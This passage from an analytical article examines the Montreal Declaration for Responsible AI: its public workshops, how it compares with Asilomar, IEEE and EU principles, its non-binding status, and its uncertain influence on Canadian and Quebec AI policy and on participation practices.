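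The Declaration narrowed or omitted other ideas. Participants raised the possibility of a moratorium, but the ten principles do not include one. Some defended a right to refuse AI tools. The Declaration instead gives people a narrower right to disconnect in their private lives, which would not help a pupil whose school adopts an AI tutor.

These similarities do not prove that the workshops caused the changes. The drafters might have added an environmental principle anyway, and Dilhac and Abrassart do not explain where each clause came from.

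### Would experts have written the same thing?

Several groups of experts were writing principles at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, produced the 23 Asilomar principles after a three-day conference in 2017. More than 1,200 researchers signed them. The engineers' association IEEE involved several hundred engineers and researchers in the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, published late that year. The European Commission chose 52 experts for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which issued its ethics guidelines in April 2019. The European group invited public comments on a draft, but none of the three based its text on public workshops with scenarios.

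Their contents overlap heavily with Montreal's. The Asilomar principles include privacy, responsibility, transparency, human control and shared benefits. IEEE's 2019 edition has well-being, transparency, accountability and people's control over their data, along with more professional concerns such as the competence of those who operate the systems. The European guidelines set seven requirements:

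- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Of the expert-drafted sets, the Asilomar principles differ most from the Montreal Declaration. They include no environmental principle, and the last five concern longer-term issues, including self-improving AI, on which the Declaration has no specific clause. On that subject, the experts at Asilomar looked further ahead than the participants in Montreal's public foresight exercise, which was set in 2025.

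Montreal's list seems slightly unusual compared with other AI ethics guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found transparency in 73, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in only six.

Dilhac and Abrassart observe that guidelines for ethical AI were converging. But their team had taken part in the European group's work between September and November 2018, so the agreement between the Montreal and European texts may partly reflect that contact. The Asilomar principles came before the Montreal workshops, so the workshops could not have influenced them. Still, the Montreal and Asilomar texts are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio attended the Asilomar conference and later helped write Montreal's preliminary version.

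A better test is to compare the Declaration with its preliminary version, which experts drafted. The seven values in that version already covered the core of the Declaration before the workshops began, so the public's contribution must be in what changed afterwards. The European experts also covered most of those changes, including diversity and the environment, with solidarity the main exception among the headings.

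Montreal's method may still have been distinctive, because a new method can lead to familiar principles, especially ones as general as respect for privacy. Dilhac and Abrassart base their claim that it was distinctive on the scale of the exercise and its use of foresight, and they acknowledge that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had also used a participatory approach.

The workshops contributed more on practical measures. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reports 190 proposals, including an ombudsman, rewards for companies whose AI does not exclude minorities, and a toll-free number for reporting discrimination by connected devices. The European expert group also attached a practical checklist to its guidelines, but it was mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, whereas the phone line would be for people with complaints.

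## Non-binding status and influence on policy

Most clauses of the Montreal Declaration use the word "must", but signing it creates no legal obligation, so a signatory that sells a discriminatory hiring system is in the same legal position as if it had never signed. Anyone can sign, as a citizen or on behalf of an organisation. The Declaration's signing page, *I sign the Declaration*, includes a thank-you to signatories for their commitment but no mention of duties, reports or penalties.

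In slides for an Italian-Canadian forum on AI in November 2021, Abitbol (2021) reported that 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the Montréal Declaration. By May 2026, the Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 organisations, an increase of more than half. There seems to be no newer count of citizens.

The organisations include the City of Montreal, hospitals, start-ups, Quebec's financial regulator (the Autorité des marchés financiers, or AMF) and its privacy regulator (the Commission d'accès à l'information). They also include the Munich "embassy" of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that its artists declared a republic. A student signed for a Canadian university in one entry on the Montréal Declaration site and classified it as a cooperative. The student may have had permission, but the entry casts some doubt on whether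 anyone checks the submissions.

The drafters expected others to turn the principles into firmer rules. According to Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration* (2019), the principles can be translated into political language and interpreted "in legal fashion". The intended readers include people who write regulations and, as Dilhac and Abrassart explain, people who want to contest a reckless use of AI or alert the public to it.

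### The charge of empty ethics

Voluntary principles may do harm, which would make the lack of sanctions more serious. A company that faces demands for a law can point to the principles it has signed, and a government can use them as a reason to wait. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, and everyone can forget the recommendations after the launch. Public workshops may even make the signature more valuable to the company, because the approval seems to come from citizens as well as professors.

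In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's guidelines "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, but the final text included no such prohibitions.

Dilhac and Abrassart report that participants and observers raised similar doubts with the Montreal organisers. Some asked whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics, and whether setting principles for AI's development amounted to endorsing it. Others doubted that public institutions were able or willing to regulate such lucrative technologies. Raso later made a related complaint, that the Declaration treats technological progress as inevitable.

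Dilhac and Abrassart share some of these concerns. They repeat a European advisory group's warning about "ethics shopping", which could shift the ethical burdens of AI to the regions with the weakest standards. They add that talk of ethics can become banal, and that people too often forget reports as soon as they come out.

### Dilhac and Abrassart's reply

Dilhac and Abrassart base their reply on what they call public ethics, ethical reflection on controversial practices that concern everyone as a member of society. One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, even if the news will depress the patient and speed up the illness. A public debate can start from shared values, such as autonomy and health, and arrive at a principle for doctors to follow. A professional body can then write the principle into its code of conduct, or a legislature can make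 it law. Dilhac and Abrassart expect AI ethics to work the same way, with regulations and audits as other possible results.

On this view, the Declaration is an early step. After the workshops, the debate has to move to the places where people make political, legal and regulatory decisions. Dilhac and Abrassart say that some recommendations need no change in the law, but that the law must change in certain fields. They also think it would be unreasonable to treat the text as final, because major innovations in AI arrive every two to five years. They want a permanent institution to organise further deliberation and revision.

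This is a good answer to the claim that non-binding ethics is inherently pointless, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Most AI developers have no equivalent of the professional bodies that can discipline doctors. The prediction also depends on politicians choosing to act, which the doubters in 2018 did not expect.

There has been some progress in fields that have professional bodies. The Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* and other material on its site point to a document on the responsible use of AI in health care and human relations. In that document, Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis, a law professor on the Declaration's scientific team, proposed a prototype code of ethics in January 2023, which would be binding only if a professional body adopted it.

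The other two parts of the reply have had mixed results. The project's site still carries the same ten principles. Some remain relevant, since Montréal Declaration Responsible AI includes clauses on telling chatbots from people and on the harmful imitation of someone's voice. As for a permanent institution, the Declaration remains an initiative of the Université de Montréal, which has funded a few related projects. Montréal Declaration (2022) describes an activity report that set priorities for increasing the text's influence. For that report, the team consulted the Declaration's authors, partners and signatory organisations, a narrower group than the one that came to the libraries in 2018.

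### What signatories did

Five years after the Declaration's launch, Bretel (2023), a doctoral student, studied its effect on organisations that had signed it in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*. Bretel contacted nearly 150 of them and obtained about ten interviews. Dilhac was one of the study's supervisors. The interviews are too few to show how the average signatory behaves, and those who agreed to talk were probably more committed than the rest.

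Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal issues in their own situations. Many had read the Declaration as a general charter of ethics and signed it despite having little to do with computing. Some had signed after experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Respondents often treated "responsibility" as another word for ethics, which makes it hard to say what they had promised to do.

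A few respondents described specific practices. In one organisation, an ethicist had supervised a project from design to market, and the engineers delegated responsibility to that person. This makes someone responsible for raising difficult questions, but the engineers may then stop raising them. Another respondent wanted models that outsiders could audit. Bretel did not compare signatories with similar organisations that had not signed, so it is unclear whether the Declaration caused any of this.

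One interview with a signatory supports the critics quite directly. The signatory observes that ethicists now regulate new technologies for longer and longer before the law arrives, because this is cheaper and more flexible for organisations. A lawyer close to the signatory was angry with ethicists for this, believing that regulating AI was a job for lawyers. The same interview contains the best defence of voluntary ethics, which is that law is strong but slow.

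### The fate of three recommendations

The 2018 report ended with eight recommendations, addressed mainly to those developing AI in Quebec and Canada. The first was to create an organisation for independent citizen scrutiny and consultation, which would also study the uses and social effects of AI. Obvia, Quebec's observatory, does much of this research. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the public research funds that support Obvia, also helped launch the Declaration project in 2017. As a research network, Obvia can publish advice and run public events, but it cannot inspect a company's system or force a ministry to answer a citizen's complaint.

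The second recommendation was a coherent policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. The federal government fairly quickly set rules for its own use of AI. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it to make or support administrative decisions, and riskier systems face stricter requirements. Officials were already drafting the directive in 2018, so the Declaration is unlikely to be its main source.

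The government found it harder to regulate companies. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have allowed a minister to order audits of companies responsible for high-impact systems. Critics complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing it, although the Montreal workshops had provided one model for doing so. In September 2023 the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI to cover the period before the act applied. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the voluntary code remained in place. This comes close to what critics of voluntary ethics fear, although the government did try to legislate.

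After the bill failed, the government set up a task force on a new AI strategy. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* lists democratic legitimacy as one of three priority areas, along with citizens' safety and the integrity of the information ecosystem. The report was advice to the government, so it is weak evidence of what the government went on to do. Quebec's innovation council was still recommending a framework law on AI in February 2024. Neither government appears to have created a general certification scheme for AI.

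Quebec's education ministry published a digital competency framework in 2019. One of its twelve dimensions is acting as an ethical citizen in the digital age. This fits the Declaration's recommendation on digital literacy well, but the framework came from a government plan of May 2018, about six months before the Declaration appeared. The framework also focuses on education, while participants at many workshop tables had asked for training for everyone.

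### Influence and resemblance

Quebec's privacy reform, Law 25, shows how hard it can be to establish the Declaration's influence. Since September 2023, an organisation that makes a decision about someone solely through automated processing of personal information has had to tell that person. If the person asks, it must also explain the reasons and "the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The Declaration similarly says that justifying a decision means making transparent "the most important factors and parameters" that shaped it.

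The wording is so similar that influence is plausible. But Law 25 does not mention the Declaration, and the European Union's data protection regulation, a major model for the reform, had covered automated decisions since May 2018. The Quebec rule does not cover decisions that a human makes on an algorithm's recommendation, whereas the Declaration has a broader clause on decisions made by AI that affect someone's life or reputation. Ignoring the Declaration carries no fine, but under Law 25 the privacy regulator can fine a company up to 10 million dollars or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for failing to inform people.

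There is better evidence that the Declaration influenced Obvia, whose researchers based a "reflexivity grid" on its ten principles. Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* describes the grid as a tool that helps AI professionals and policymakers think through the ethics of a system. Using the grid is also voluntary.

The same page includes a report on AI in finance that the AMF published in November 2021, after two years of work with Dilhac and his research group, Algora Lab. In July 2025 the AMF published a draft guideline on AI for the financial institutions it supervises. This is the kind of route from ethics to regulation that Dilhac and Abrassart described in 2018. However, the AMF's documented collaboration with Dilhac does not prove that any particular rule in the draft came from the Declaration.

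Evidence of the Declaration's international recognition is easier to find than evidence of its adoption. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, catalogues it in *Areas for future action in responsible AI* (2025), alongside IEEE and technical standards committees. Its inclusion shows that specialists know about the Declaration, but does not show that any government has followed it.

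### The Open Dialogue on AI Ethics

In 2020, while UNESCO was preparing a recommendation on the ethics of AI, Algora Lab and the AI institute Mila worked with it to run the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics, which followed the Montreal model of deliberation. According to the Montréal Declaration site, the dialogue included about 50 deliberative activities and was meant to inform recommendations for governing AI. The choice to hold many small sessions followed the same reasoning as in 2018. It is unclear whether Abrassart was involved.

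As in Montreal, participants discussed a text that experts had already drafted, in this case a group of 24 appointed by UNESCO. The group revised its draft after the consultations, and UNESCO's member states then negotiated the wording and adopted the recommendation in November 2021. UNESCO also consulted people through an online survey and regional meetings, so it is difficult to tell which changes came from the Open Dialogue. The dialogue is documented as public input into the drafting, but no published account appears to trace a specific clause to a workshop.

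The UNESCO text is not legally binding either, but unlike the Declaration, it comes with a duty to report: member states are supposed to describe periodically what they have done about it. A similar duty for the Declaration's 306 organisations would not make the principles enforceable, but it would let outsiders compare the organisations' promises with their actions.

### Participation in practice in 2025 and 2026

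In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) quote the Declaration's clause on public deliberation in their analysis of 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Such documents recommend involving people outside the company for reasons that include giving affected communities more power and anticipating risks. To see what companies do, the researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

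Of the practitioners surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. While 32% said it affected people who did not use it, 11% had involved such people. Many more, 58%, had involved typical users. Kallina and colleagues found no significant sign that practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

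When outsiders were involved, it was usually late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with the people it would affect, and nearly all said that managers or client companies set the goal.

The survey used a convenience sample recruited mostly through an online platform, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. It also did not measure compliance with the Declaration, whose clause on citizen deliberation applies only to public AI systems. Only 28% of practitioners named legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Only 11% named giving agency to the people affected, and they ranked it near the bottom. For the dispute over voluntary principles, these results suggest that a legal duty to consult people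 would change more than another statement recommending consultation.

A Montreal study points to a related problem in the public sector. For *Leviers de renforcement de l’implication citoyenne dans la gouvernance de l’IA*, Nono Defo (2026) interviewed 24 people about AI in urban transport, six each from government, research, organisations and the general public. Drawing on earlier research, the paper describes participation in such projects as often limited to consultations, passive collection of opinions or requests for information. The City of Montreal has signed the Declaration, but the paper is not an audit of the city.

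Nono Defo recommends replacing traditional consultations with more dynamic formats, including participatory and foresight workshops. This seems similar to Abrassart's method. The bibliography does not list the Declaration, but it does list Nantel's 2025 document, which reproduces Abrassart's classification of methods, so there may be an indirect connection.

The interviews also suggest that format alone is not enough. Government interviewees mostly treated weak participation as a matter of access and ability, and paid less attention to who makes the decisions. One of the researchers argued that people will not take part unless they see that they can change something.
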